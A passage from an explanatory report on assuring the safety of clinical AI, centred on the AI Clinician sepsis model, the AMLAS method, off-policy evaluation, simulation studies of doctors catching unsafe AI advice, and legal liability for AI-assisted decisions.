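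The model also does not account for how a patient reached the current state, so it could recommend a sudden change in the vasopressor dose where doctors would normally adjust it gradually. Jia (2021), in *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, treated such sudden changes as the central hazard in her analysis of a sepsis model. She used SHARD, the guide-word method also used by the MammoBot team, to derive safety requirements, and then modified that model.

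The reward is based on survival at 90 days, which matters a great deal to patients but comes long after any single dose and depends on many other things. It also gives the same +100 to a patient who recovers fully and one who needs dialysis for life. Rewarding a good blood pressure would give much quicker feedback, but could teach the model to improve blood pressure at the patient's expense. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) cites trials in which treatments improved short-term measures but worsened survival.

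Specifying the objective for sepsis treatment remains an open problem. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe the outcomes that matter as sparse, delayed and hard to specify. They try to learn the objective from written accounts of patients' care, which contain some information missing from the structured data.

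### AMLAS, a method for learned components

AMLAS, York's method for assuring a learned component, is meant to connect a model's technical targets to the harm they should prevent. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) assumes that engineers have already identified the whole system's hazards, stated what risk is acceptable and worked out how the learned component could contribute to each hazard. AMLAS then covers the component in six stages, each of which ends with a written part of the safety case. The team may have to return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem late.

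Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician:

| Stage | The team's task | In the sepsis study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet | Avoid dangerous doses of fluid and vasopressor |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn these into conditions that engineers can test on the model | Four hazardous scenarios with thresholds |
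| 3. Data management | Specify, collect and check the data | Left to the 2018 work |
| 4. Model learning | Train the model to meet the requirements | Retraining with a penalty |
| 5. Model verification | Test whether it meets them | A count of hazardous decisions |
| 6. Model deployment | Integrate the model and test it in the system | Not attempted |

The second stage involves the most translation of system requirements into model requirements. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that must correctly locate pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. The model draws a box around each person it detects, so it must meet the requirement that no box is more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. Engineers can test this on images with pedestrians marked by hand. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS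 in full to a similar task, automatic braking for pedestrians, and notes that the process yields 34 separate pieces of safety evidence.

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, where each training example comes with the correct answer, though they expect reinforcement learning to benefit from parts of it. Nobody can label the correct dose for a septic patient in this way. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that AMLAS always bases its safety requirements on a model's performance and robustness. Performance can't be measured directly for sepsis treatment, so Festor and colleagues specified what the model should avoid.

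### Four hazardous scenarios

Doctors disagree about the best treatment for sepsis, but Festor and colleagues argue that some decisions are obviously dangerous. They worked with clinical experts and used the published literature to define four such decisions, which cover giving too little or too much of each treatment. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough sign of how much fluid is in the circulation. In the table, MAP is mean arterial pressure, and both pressures are in mmHg.

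| Scenario | Patient's condition | Dose counted as unsafe | Decision points with this condition | Doctors' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Highest vasopressor level, above 0.65 µg per kg of body weight a minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP at most 55 and CVP at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
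| D | MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15, and more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid level, above 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Festor and colleagues then changed the reward. Whenever a decision in the training data met one of these definitions, they subtracted 30 points, a figure they found by trial and error. They retrained the model and counted unsafe decisions across all 984,269 decision points in the training data:

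| Who decided | Unsafe decisions | Change from doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | |
| Original model | 20,079 | 7% fewer |
| Retrained model | 18,929 | 12% fewer |

(The doctors' four counts in the first table add up to 22,489. Decisions that met two definitions may explain some of the difference, but Festor and colleagues do not account for it.)

The penalty had a modest effect. The original model already made fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors, and retraining with the penalty removed another 1,150, or about 6 per cent of those that remained. Because the retrained model still made unsafe decisions, the penalty was not a constraint in the ordinary sense, although Imperial College London describes the study as improving performance "within predefined safety constraints".

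A penalty makes an action less attractive without forbidding it. Suppose the model estimates that a patient with low blood pressure has a 95 per cent chance of survival without treatment and 90 per cent with it. On a scale from −100 to +100, the expected rewards are

No treatment: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90

Treatment: 0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 100 = 80

The original model would recommend no treatment. A 30-point penalty lowers the expected reward for no treatment to 60, so the retrained model would recommend treatment. But if the model had put survival with treatment at 75 per cent, the expected reward for treatment would be 50, and the model would still recommend no treatment. On this scale, 30 points corresponds to 15 percentage points of survival, so the penalty is too small whenever the model estimates that withholding treatment raises survival by more than that.

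Coarse states may be another reason so many unsafe decisions remain. If a state includes some patients with a pressure of 53 and others with 60, and the model recommends one dose for all of them, that dose can suit most of the group and still count as unsafe for a few.

The hospital could instead block the four decisions with a rule outside the model, much as Winther and Fredriksen leave safety to conventional technology. That would be a good idea only if decisions that meet the four definitions are nearly always mistakes, and the doctors' own figures cast doubt on that.

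### Who was wrong in the low-pressure cases

In scenario A, doctors gave little or no treatment at 53.7 per cent of the decision points where blood pressure was very low. Either intensive care doctors at a leading teaching hospital were wrong in most of these cases, or the definition classes many reasonable decisions as unsafe.

Some of the doctors' decisions in the records were probably mistakes. Intensive care doctors are busy, and Habli, Lawton and Porter mention clinical inertia, the habit of leaving a treatment unchanged when the patient's condition has changed. A model trained on these records could learn the same habits. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote, warns that AI can replicate bad practice if people use it improperly.

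But much of the evidence favours the other explanation. Festor and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated when the patient had less organ failure, was not sedated and had low lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. They suggest that doctors tolerated the low pressure because the patient was otherwise fairly well. They acknowledge that no clear threshold defines low blood pressure.

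Doctors had stopped trying to raise blood pressure in some patients who were dying. Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude these patients, but Festor and colleagues expect that some remained. Those patients would have inflated the doctors' count and trained the model to leave low pressure untreated. Scenario B has the same problem, because doctors deliberately keep blood pressure high after some brain haemorrhages, when narrowed arteries threaten the brain's blood supply.

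Specialists could partly resolve this by reading the clinical notes for a random sample of the 15,630 decisions and judging how many were wrong. If they found that only 1 in 5 was, retraining might have removed mostly mistakes or mostly sound decisions, and the total of 18,929 would not show which. The 12 per cent reduction shows that the retrained model follows the four definitions more closely than doctors do, which is evidence of greater safety only to the extent that the definitions are right.

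Festor and colleagues tried a range of blood-pressure thresholds to check whether the original model's advantage over doctors depended on the exact numbers. The difference remained statistically significant in every scenario except C. This supports the finding, but the test treats every decision point as independent even though many come from the same patient's stay, so the results are less certain than they look. The count for the retrained model also comes from its training data. It shows that the penalty had an effect, but a count on new patients would be better evidence that the effect holds beyond those data.

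### Judging a policy from records of other decisions

Hospitals can check a program that predicts sepsis, such as Epic's alarm, by comparing its warnings with which patients later developed sepsis. They cannot check a treatment policy this way, because the records contain only what happened after the dose the patient received. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that sepsis is so complex that a treatment's effect on an individual patient is "largely unknowable".

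Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would have performed, using records of other people's decisions. Komorowski and colleagues used a version called weighted importance sampling. It weights each past patient by how closely the doctors' decisions match the new policy, then takes the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

The weights can become extremely unequal. Suppose that doctors gave the model's preferred dose to half of the patients in a certain state, and one particular alternative to a quarter. For the evaluation, Komorowski and colleagues assumed that the model's policy would choose the preferred dose 99 per cent of the time and share the other 1 per cent among the remaining 24 actions. Each step multiplies a patient's weight by the policy's probability of the dose divided by the doctors' probability:

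Preferred dose: 0.99 / 0.5 ≈ 2

Alternative dose: (0.01 / 24) / 0.25 ≈ 0.0017

A single disagreement therefore makes the weight more than 1,000 times smaller than agreement would. The average patient had about 14 steps. If doctors and the model agreed at random half the time, they would agree at every step for only about 1 patient in 16,000 (2^14), and the Boston test set had 3,417 patients. Agreement isn't random, though, and it is probably highest for stable patients who need little treatment, so those patients could dominate the estimate.

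Something like this seems to have happened in the 2018 results. The calculation discounts rewards by 1 per cent for each step of delay, so a patient who survives after the full 18 steps contributes 100 × 0.99^17 ≈ 84.3. The model's estimated value was 84.5, and the middle half of the repeated estimates ran from 84.3 to 87.7. Taken literally, this means that hardly anyone treated according to the model would die, although 16.4 per cent of patients in the database died in hospital. More likely, a few patients, nearly all of whom survived, determined the result.

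Critics also noticed that in the 2018 paper's own comparison, a policy of giving no patient any fluid or vasopressor usually scored higher than the doctors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, argued that the evaluation leaves out the hardest cases. If a very sick patient dies despite good treatment, the death counts against the doctors but hardly counts against a model that would have done something different.

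In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues explained that the estimate for the no-drug policy uses only patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They added that their model recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave, so it had not simply learned to withhold treatment. The second point answers one part of the criticism well. The first amounts to conceding the main part, because it means that a policy's score, including the AI Clinician's, depends on which patients happen to match it. Komorowski and colleagues also wrote that "little inference can be drawn" where the model and the doctors differ, which is where any benefit or harm to patients would occur.

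The same weakness affects the finding that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the model's. Doctors may find it easier to give a standard dose to a patient who is recovering anyway. The comparison also averaged each patient's doses over the whole stay so, as Komorowski and colleagues point out, someone who received a litre too much and later a litre too little would count as a perfect match.

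Jeter and colleagues' attempt to rebuild the model is weaker evidence. They used one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and showed one patient for whom their version recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues reasonably objected that this was a different model with different patients, and that one case proves little. The patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances.

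Their criticism of the 4-hour steps is stronger. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a doctor restores it with a vasopressor within the same four hours, the average for that step may look normal, and the model could learn that vasopressors suit patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours is coarse and that the model "could have learnt some incorrect decisions". They stressed that the model was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Imperial's press office had given its announcement a more optimistic title, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

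The developers' choices can also change what a model recommends. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* describes tests of a different algorithm on the same kind of sepsis decision, in which changing the input features, the length of a time step, the reward or even the random starting values could significantly alter the learned policy. If two models built from the same records recommend different doses, at least one is not optimal.

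These problems also affect the safety study. Festor and colleagues say that making the model safer reduced its performance only slightly, because the retrained model's estimated value was 90, against 99.5 for the original and 0 for doctors. On the 2018 scale, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, and 0 would mean that about half of the doctors' patients died, but only about 19 per cent of the Boston patients died within 90 days. Unless the scale had changed, these estimates cannot be right, and they give little support to the claim that performance fell only slightly. Festor and colleagues did not try to estimate what happened to patients after safe and unsafe decisions, because of the same difficulties with off-policy evaluation.

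### What remains after retraining

The retrained model made 18,929 unsafe recommendations, about one for every 52 decision points, which gives a rough estimate of how often a hazard arises. To estimate the risk, as for the infusion pump, the hospital would also need the probability and severity of harm and how often doctors would follow such a recommendation, none of which the study measured.

Like an accuracy figure, the total weights every error equally. Leaving a patient with a pressure of 40 untreated for a day may be fatal, while a short time at 54 may do no harm.

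AMLAS requires a criterion for acceptable risk before work on the model begins. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking it from the performance of an existing system, from safety standards, or from people who understand the setting, such as doctors and other users. Festor and colleagues compare the model with doctors, which is a "no worse than before" criterion, but they don't say how many unsafe recommendations a hospital could accept. If thousands of the doctors' decisions counted as unsafe were actually sound, the baseline is also lenient, because a model could have fewer recommendations counted as unsafe than the doctors and still make more real mistakes.

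The four scenarios cover only some of the hazards. Festor and colleagues name others that a finished system would have to address, such as giving fluid quickly to someone with heart failure or fluid on the lungs. The scenarios also omit Jia's hazard, a sharp change in the vasopressor dose. Each scenario covers one decision at a time, so the model could switch between no vasopressor and a high dose every few hours without meeting any of the definitions. Festor and colleagues describe their approach as "necessary but not sufficient", which is fair. Its main achievement is to replace a vague concern about black-box models with four specific statements that doctors can dispute and engineers can test.

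### Newer models and prospective tests

Researchers have continued to build sepsis models from past records. One is OVISS, a reinforcement-learning model for deciding when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor that doctors usually add when the first drug is not enough. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* implies in its headline that earlier use caused the reduction, but also reports that no randomised trial has identified the best time to start. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal for intensive care doctors, suggests that following patients' changing condition helps such a model distinguish causation from coincidence. It may help with factors in the records, but the model cannot adjust for doctors' unrecorded reasons for their treatment decisions.

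Randomised trials have failed to find a difference between generous and restricted fluids. *The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026), presented at an emergency medicine conference in May, starts from that result and uses observational records to predict which strategy would suit each patient. Its aim is a narrower version of the AI Clinician's original one, and it will need the same kind of confirmation.

In July 2026, York published version 1.1 of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, its guidance for whole autonomous systems (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still see gaps between the assurance that AI-based systems can offer and the level expected of conventional safety-critical systems. They expect a combination of methods to reduce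 these gaps but not necessarily close them.

The AI Clinician's developers have said since 2018 that it needs prospective testing, in which the software runs on live data from new patients. Imperial has registered an observational study of the tool at two sites, with 15 planned participants, according to FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations*. A study of that size can show whether the software handles late or missing laboratory results and whether its recommendations make sense to staff, but it is too small to show whether more patients survive. A randomised trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a fall in mortality from 20 to 18 per cent.

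A trial would also test how doctors use the model, since they could accept, adjust or ignore each recommendation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examines how such advice affects their choices. Researchers have also used bedside simulations, which put no patients at risk, to study whether doctors would catch a dangerous recommendation.

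## Intensive care staff as the safeguard against AI errors

Most plans for tools like the AI Clinician depend on doctors catching dangerous recommendations. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) reports that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review an AI's output before anyone acts on it. Under ISO 14971 this review is a risk control, so it needs evidence that it works, just as a clamp on an infusion pump does.

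A clinician's review of AI advice protects patients only if the clinician notices when the advice is wrong, has the time and information to judge it, feels free to disagree, and still has the skill to decide without the tool. A hospital can test each of these conditions. If a safety case states only that "a doctor makes the final decision", it assumes all four without evidence.

It may also take for granted that doctors are as alert in the cases where the tool goes wrong as in any others. Suppose a tool gives unsafe advice in 1 case out of 50, and doctors on average miss 1 unsafe recommendation in 6. If the two are unrelated, the rate of unsafe treatment is

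1/50 × 1/6 = 1/300

But the tool may go wrong mostly with confusing patients, who confuse doctors as well. If doctors miss half of the unsafe recommendations for those patients, the rate is

1/50 × 1/2 = 1/100

That is three times as high, with the same tool and the same doctors.

### What staff would need from an autonomous pump

The SAM project at the University of York studied an autonomous infusion pump that intensive care staff would supervise, and included 26 interviews. The project's guidance, *Validation of safety requirements*, gives examples of requirements that can come from consulting the people affected. In these examples, staff should keep their core clinical skills so that they can take over when the pump fails, and training should address the temptation to rely on it too much. Staff should be able to override the pump, and its alerts should show them what it is doing without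 overloading them. Hospitals should introduce it gradually, starting where the risk is low.

These requirements are sensible but conflict with each other. Nurses need to keep adjusting vasopressors themselves to stay good at it, so the hospital would have to switch the automation off regularly or pay for simulator practice. Either would use up some of the time the pump was meant to save. Most of the requirements are also too vague to test. A testable version might require that, six months after the pump arrives, a nurse can take over within two minutes and bring a simulated patient's blood pressure back to its target.

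Some evidence supports the concern that using AI erodes clinicians' skills. In an observational study at several centres, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported a risk of deskilling among endoscopists exposed to AI during colonoscopy. Colonoscopy is quite unlike adjusting an infusion, but in both cases staff who use AI get less practice at a task they may suddenly have to do alone.

Consulting staff also shows where their work differs from what designers imagine. Tools like the AI Clinician recommend a dose to a doctor, but intensive care doctors usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output and let the bedside nurse adjust the dose to reach it (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 2025). The designers' safeguard is therefore a doctor who does not normally set the dose. Nurses need the training and authority to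 reject the recommendations if they are to act on them. If only doctors see the recommendations, they will be checking doses that they seldom choose themselves.

### Six patients in a simulation suite

Festor and colleagues tested whether intensive care doctors would stop dangerous advice about sepsis. They recruited 38 doctors, mostly through a London hospital trust, and sent each on a simulated ward round of six patients. Each patient was a mannequin with a working monitor, a paper chart and handover notes, and a researcher played the nurse.

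The doctor assessed the patient and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then displayed a recommendation that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's. The doctor could change the doses, ask for a second opinion, and say whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme over- or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

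| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations shown | 152 | 76 |
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |

The doctors clearly distinguished dangerous advice from safe advice, but would have let about 1 unsafe recommendation in 6 go ahead. The study's summary gives a more favourable figure, with 92 per cent rejecting the unsafe advice. This includes doctors who did not stop it but asked for a senior opinion, on the reasonable assumption that a senior colleague would probably have stopped it. However, doctors had wanted a second opinion in 40 per cent of cases before they saw any recommendation, so some of those requests may not have been a response to the error. The senior colleague may also be off site and asleep during a night shift.

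Junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for senior doctors. A hospital that relies on junior staff as the safeguard therefore also relies on someone being available to give that opinion.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the "nurse" then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the recommendation. Only two of the 38 doctors changed their minds. Both were junior, and both let through unsafe advice they had been about to stop. Two people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a colleague's confidence in a machine can evidently weaken the safeguard.

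### Why the ward may be harder

Several features of the experiment made errors easier to catch than they would be on a ward. The doctors had no time pressure and no other patients. They had already settled on their own doses, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively. The researchers then asked them outright whether they would stop the advice, which strongly hinted that some of it might need stopping. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the share that doctors stopped.

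However, some doctors who let "unsafe" advice through may have had a defensible reason, because the ratings were not beyond dispute. The companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, reports that other doctors agreed with 93 per cent of the safe and unsafe ratings when the researchers piloted the cases.

The proportion of unsafe advice in the simulation was also unrealistically high, at one recommendation in three. The retrained AI Clinician made about one unsafe recommendation for every 52 decision points. If doctors responded to such a tool exactly as they did in the simulation, then out of 52,000 recommendations they would stop 830 of the 1,000 unsafe ones and let 170 through. They would also stop 29 per cent of the 51,000 safe ones, or about 14,800, so only about 1 stop in 19 would prevent an unsafe treatment.

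Doctors differ widely about sepsis doses, so those who stop safe advice may have good reasons for preferring their own dose. But a doctor who overrules the tool 19 times to prevent one unsafe treatment gets little sign that the effort is worthwhile. Over months, some doctors will probably check the advice less carefully, which an hour-long simulation cannot measure, and the figure of 83 per cent would then be too high.

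### Imperfect advice in hard cases

The simulation used dangers that most doctors would recognise. In a complicated case the best treatment is unclear, so bad advice is harder to recognise. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* reports an experiment on such cases, run from October to December 2025, with advice from a working model.

The researchers first compared the model's recommendations with doctors' past decisions for 6,928 patients, using weighted importance sampling, the method that caused problems for the AI Clinician. The model did better overall, but it had no advantage among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems or those for whom the model rated very different treatments as plausible. Doctors might most want help with these patients.

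The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians written accounts of up to six complex cases. Each physician saw one type of AI advice, except in one case that had no advice, for comparison. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand, and the researchers counted how often physicians chose a top-rated one.

| Advice shown | Physicians' best choices | Best choices if they had always followed the advice |
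|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself, which is encouraging for their role as a safeguard. But none of the three groups did significantly better than physicians without AI. The gain from 47.1 to 56.3 per cent could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the tool was useful in these cases.

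The physicians chose the recommended treatment 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when they decided unaided, and poor recommendations influenced them about as much as good ones. Many seem to have avoided a bad choice by changing only part of the recommended plan. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluid with a different vasopressor plan, and these choices were far more likely to be among the best than more distant ones. Such small changes would not help if the model were badly wrong, because they work only when the bad advice is close to good advice.

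False warnings can also steer doctors away from the right drug. In the group that saw options to avoid, physicians' use of a good treatment fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent when the tool warned against it.

The researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to preserve independent judgement, but the single recommendation worked best. A few physicians said it had made them reconsider the patient, while others found several conflicting options confusing. The physicians were mostly academics willing to take part in a study of AI, and they judged written cases, taking a median of 106 seconds for each decision. The study used specialists' ratings in place of patient outcomes because nobody knows what would have happened to the patients.

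### Whether explanations help

To show doctors why the tool recommended a dose, the screen in the simulation gave four kinds of explanation, including the five measurements that had most influenced the advice and the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. These doctors looked at the AI screen 37 per cent more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more often at the explanations, the chart or the monitor. They seem to have judged the dose itself against what they already had in mind.

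This means a manufacturer cannot list "the system explains its advice" as a risk control without testing whether staff catch more errors with the explanations. A doctor might still read an explanation quickly and benefit from it.

The explanation may also misrepresent how the model reached its result. For medical images, software often produces a heat map meant to highlight the areas that influenced the result, but McCradden (2024) warns that these maps are unreliable. A radiologist may trust a wrong diagnosis because the map highlights a plausible spot.

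*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) uses STPA to look for problems of this kind. It leaves out algorithm failures and focuses on the interaction between the clinician and the software. It identifies 12 unsafe actions, such as accepting a diagnosis without checking it or disregarding the AI altogether, and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. Including disregard of the AI is useful because a doctor who always ignores a good tool also harms patients. But some of the resulting constraints only restate the problem. For example, "Clinician must not rely too heavily" on the system describes the desired behaviour, but engineers cannot build or test it as written.

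Their design guidelines are more concrete. One is to show clinicians when different explanation methods disagree, since this suggests that the case needs a closer look. To try this out, they ran two heat-map methods on 40 images of moles and melanomas and measured how much the highlighted areas overlapped, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.13, so the two methods mostly highlighted different parts of each image.

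Hagiwara and colleagues treat an agreement score of 0.4 or lower as a warning. With an average of 0.13 and little variation between images, almost every image would trigger the warning, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. Their example of a suspicious case scored 0.363, much higher than average. They did not test whether the model was wrong more often when the methods disagreed, and clinicians have not yet tried the interface. The experiment does show that two respectable methods can give a doctor different accounts of the same diagnosis.

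### The oversight dilemma

Even a doctor who can judge every recommendation has to decide how much effort to put into each one. Habli, Lawton and Porter write that a clinician who forms an independent opinion each time gains little from the tool, while one who accepts its advice blindly is no safeguard against its errors. They conclude that nobody can assure the tool in isolation, because the clinician is now part of the system.

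The dilemma is worst when checking the AI's advice takes as much work as producing it. To judge a recommended vasopressor dose, a doctor has to examine the patient, read the chart and consider heart and kidney function. By then the doctor has more or less chosen a dose, so the tool has saved no time.

Other AI output is quicker to check. Suppose a doctor needs six minutes to write a clinical note and two minutes to read and correct a draft from an AI scribe. The doctor saves four minutes and still reads every word. If a program marks a possible tumour on a scan, the radiologist can look at that spot in seconds, and if it warns that two drugs interact, a pharmacist can look up the interaction.

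Clinicians can check an AI's output for wrong entries more quickly than for omissions. A doctor reviewing an AI-written note can see a wrong dose, but has to remember the whole consultation to notice a missing allergy. A radiologist can quickly reject a false mark on a scan, but has to read the whole scan to find an unmarked tumour. Checking for omissions therefore takes almost as much work as doing the task without the AI. A safety case should report separately how often clinicians catch each kind of error, because an average would hide the lower rate for omissions.

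A tool can also be useful without saving time. A doctor who decides first and then looks at the advice, as in the simulation, gains a second opinion. Doctors in the simulation changed their prescription in 46 per cent of cases after seeing the advice, which could benefit patients if the advice is good. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, point out that this arrangement solves the problem only when doctor and tool agree. When they disagree, the doctor still faces the dilemma, but for fewer patients, and can spend the available time on them.

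Lawton and colleagues would rather change what the tool produces. A diabetes program could predict how each treatment would affect blood tests or the risk of a heart attack, and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. Keeping the patient's preferences in the decision is a good reason to do this, but the proposal is less convincing as a safeguard. A doctor can't check a predicted heart attack risk at the bedside any more easily than a recommended drug, and in the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw several options chose about as well as those who saw none. However, that experiment didn't include a conversation with a patient, so it didn't fully test the proposal.

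### Responsibility for a wrong recommendation

Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for an action only if the person had control over it and understood it and its likely consequences well enough. Recklessness and negligence do not count as excuses. Habli, Lawton and Porter argue that a clinician meets these conditions for the decision to accept the software's advice, but not for the reasoning that produced it. The developers and safety engineers don't fully meet them either, because they could neither specify every clinical situation nor foresee what the software would recommend in each one. The responsibility gap arises when a patient is harmed and nobody involved had the control and understanding that would normally justify blame.

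The responsibility gap is easy to overstate. A hospital that bought a tool without asking how it performs on its own patients had both control and knowledge, as did a developer who hid poor test results. If everyone did their part carefully, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the patient still needs compensation. That is a question of legal liability, which Habli, Lawton and Porter deliberately leave aside.

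In English law, Lawton and colleagues expect liability to settle on the clinician. They compare this to a heat sink, the piece of metal that draws unwanted heat away from a circuit, and call the clinician a "liability sink". Their reasoning follows the choices of an injured patient's lawyer:

- A claim against the developer for a defective product requires proof of the defect, which is difficult and expensive with an opaque model. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, software supplied without hardware appears not to be a product at all.
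- A negligence claim against the doctor is familiar and needs less evidence about causes. The hospital is vicariously liable for its employee, so there is money to pay the damages, but the claim still depends on a finding that the doctor was at fault.
- The doctor may then try to recover part of the damages from the developer, but has to prove the developer's liability, and the contract may exclude such claims.

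The argument concerns what claimants can most easily prove, and Lawton and colleagues do not count any cases. Organisations that defend doctors take a similar view. In January 2026 they told doctors that a faulty AI is no defence to a negligence claim and that they should treat it as "just another tool" (Pye, 2026, *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn*). In June the Medical Protection Society warned that, under current product liability rules, doctors could be held "wholly liable" when an AI gives bad advice, for example by wrongly recommending a higher dose of the blood thinner warfarin (The Guardian, 2026). The society wants the law changed (Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*). It helps pay for claims against its members, so it has a financial interest in moving liability elsewhere.

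Some lawyers think doctors are better protected than this. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) argues that a doctor who relies on a tool endorsed by an institution such as NICE, which issues national treatment guidance, is at first sight acting reasonably. The protection weakens if the doctor ignores the tool's instructions, uses it beyond its intended purpose, or relies on it for a patient group in which it has not been validated. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* notes that doctors in the EU are liable only for breaches of their own duties, not for a device's technical errors as such.

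This is a good reply to the claim that doctors must bear liability for every error a machine makes, but it does less for a doctor who couldn't have known about a weakness in the tool. To use the protection, a doctor has to know which patients the tool was validated on. Lawton and colleagues give the example of a diabetes program that is less accurate for some ethnic groups without the doctor knowing. The manufacturer and the hospital can find this out much more easily, so a fair rule would require them to tell the doctor and hold them liable if they don't.

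Under the learned intermediary doctrine in American law, a drug company can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that the doctrine works differently when AI advises a clinician and when it advises patients directly. If courts extended the doctrine to developers whose tools advise clinicians, a warning in the manual might be enough to protect the developer and leave the doctor to face the patient's claim.

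Liability also affects whether doctors feel free to disagree with an AI. Toro-Tobon describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst when an AI flags it as probably cancer. If the specialist accepts the flag, the patient undergoes an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it requires the specialist to justify the decision in writing and reassure the patient, and exposes them to a claim for delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. A specialist who thinks about self-protection will order the biopsy. The safeguard then fails even though the doctor noticed the error, had time to judge it, and judged correctly.

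NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the NHS in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion*. The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, and to give a better reason than that the system produced it. The record protects the doctor and shows the hospital where staff decisions differ from the software's recommendations. Writing it takes time, so a sensible hospital would ask for it when advice is high-risk or disputed rather than for every dose.

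An investigator needs more than the doctor's reasons. In the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*, Macrae (2026) argued that explaining how AI contributed to harm means examining the whole organisation around it and treating staff and software as one system. In a reply, *After harm involving AI*, Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026) propose following the patient's journey to establish how the AI's output entered the clinical decision before anyone assigns responsibility. They think investigators can do this without examining every calculation inside the model, much as they already reconstruct a doctor's decisions without access to the doctor's mind. To ensure investigators have enough evidence, they suggest that hospitals and manufacturers may need new duties to log, keep and share it. For a sepsis tool, the log might include the model version, the data it received, the screen as the doctor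 saw it and the dose the nurse gave. The hospital could also use the log to count how often its staff stop unsafe advice during routine care.

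## Eye screening, skin cancer and sepsis alarms: error rates on trial and in use

Some medical AI programs can assess a photograph of an eye or a mole and decide, without a clinician checking, that the patient does not need a specialist. If the program is wrong, nobody at the appointment is likely to notice. The case for its safety rests mainly on measured error rates and on what happens to the patients it misclassifies.

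### Sensitivity and specificity

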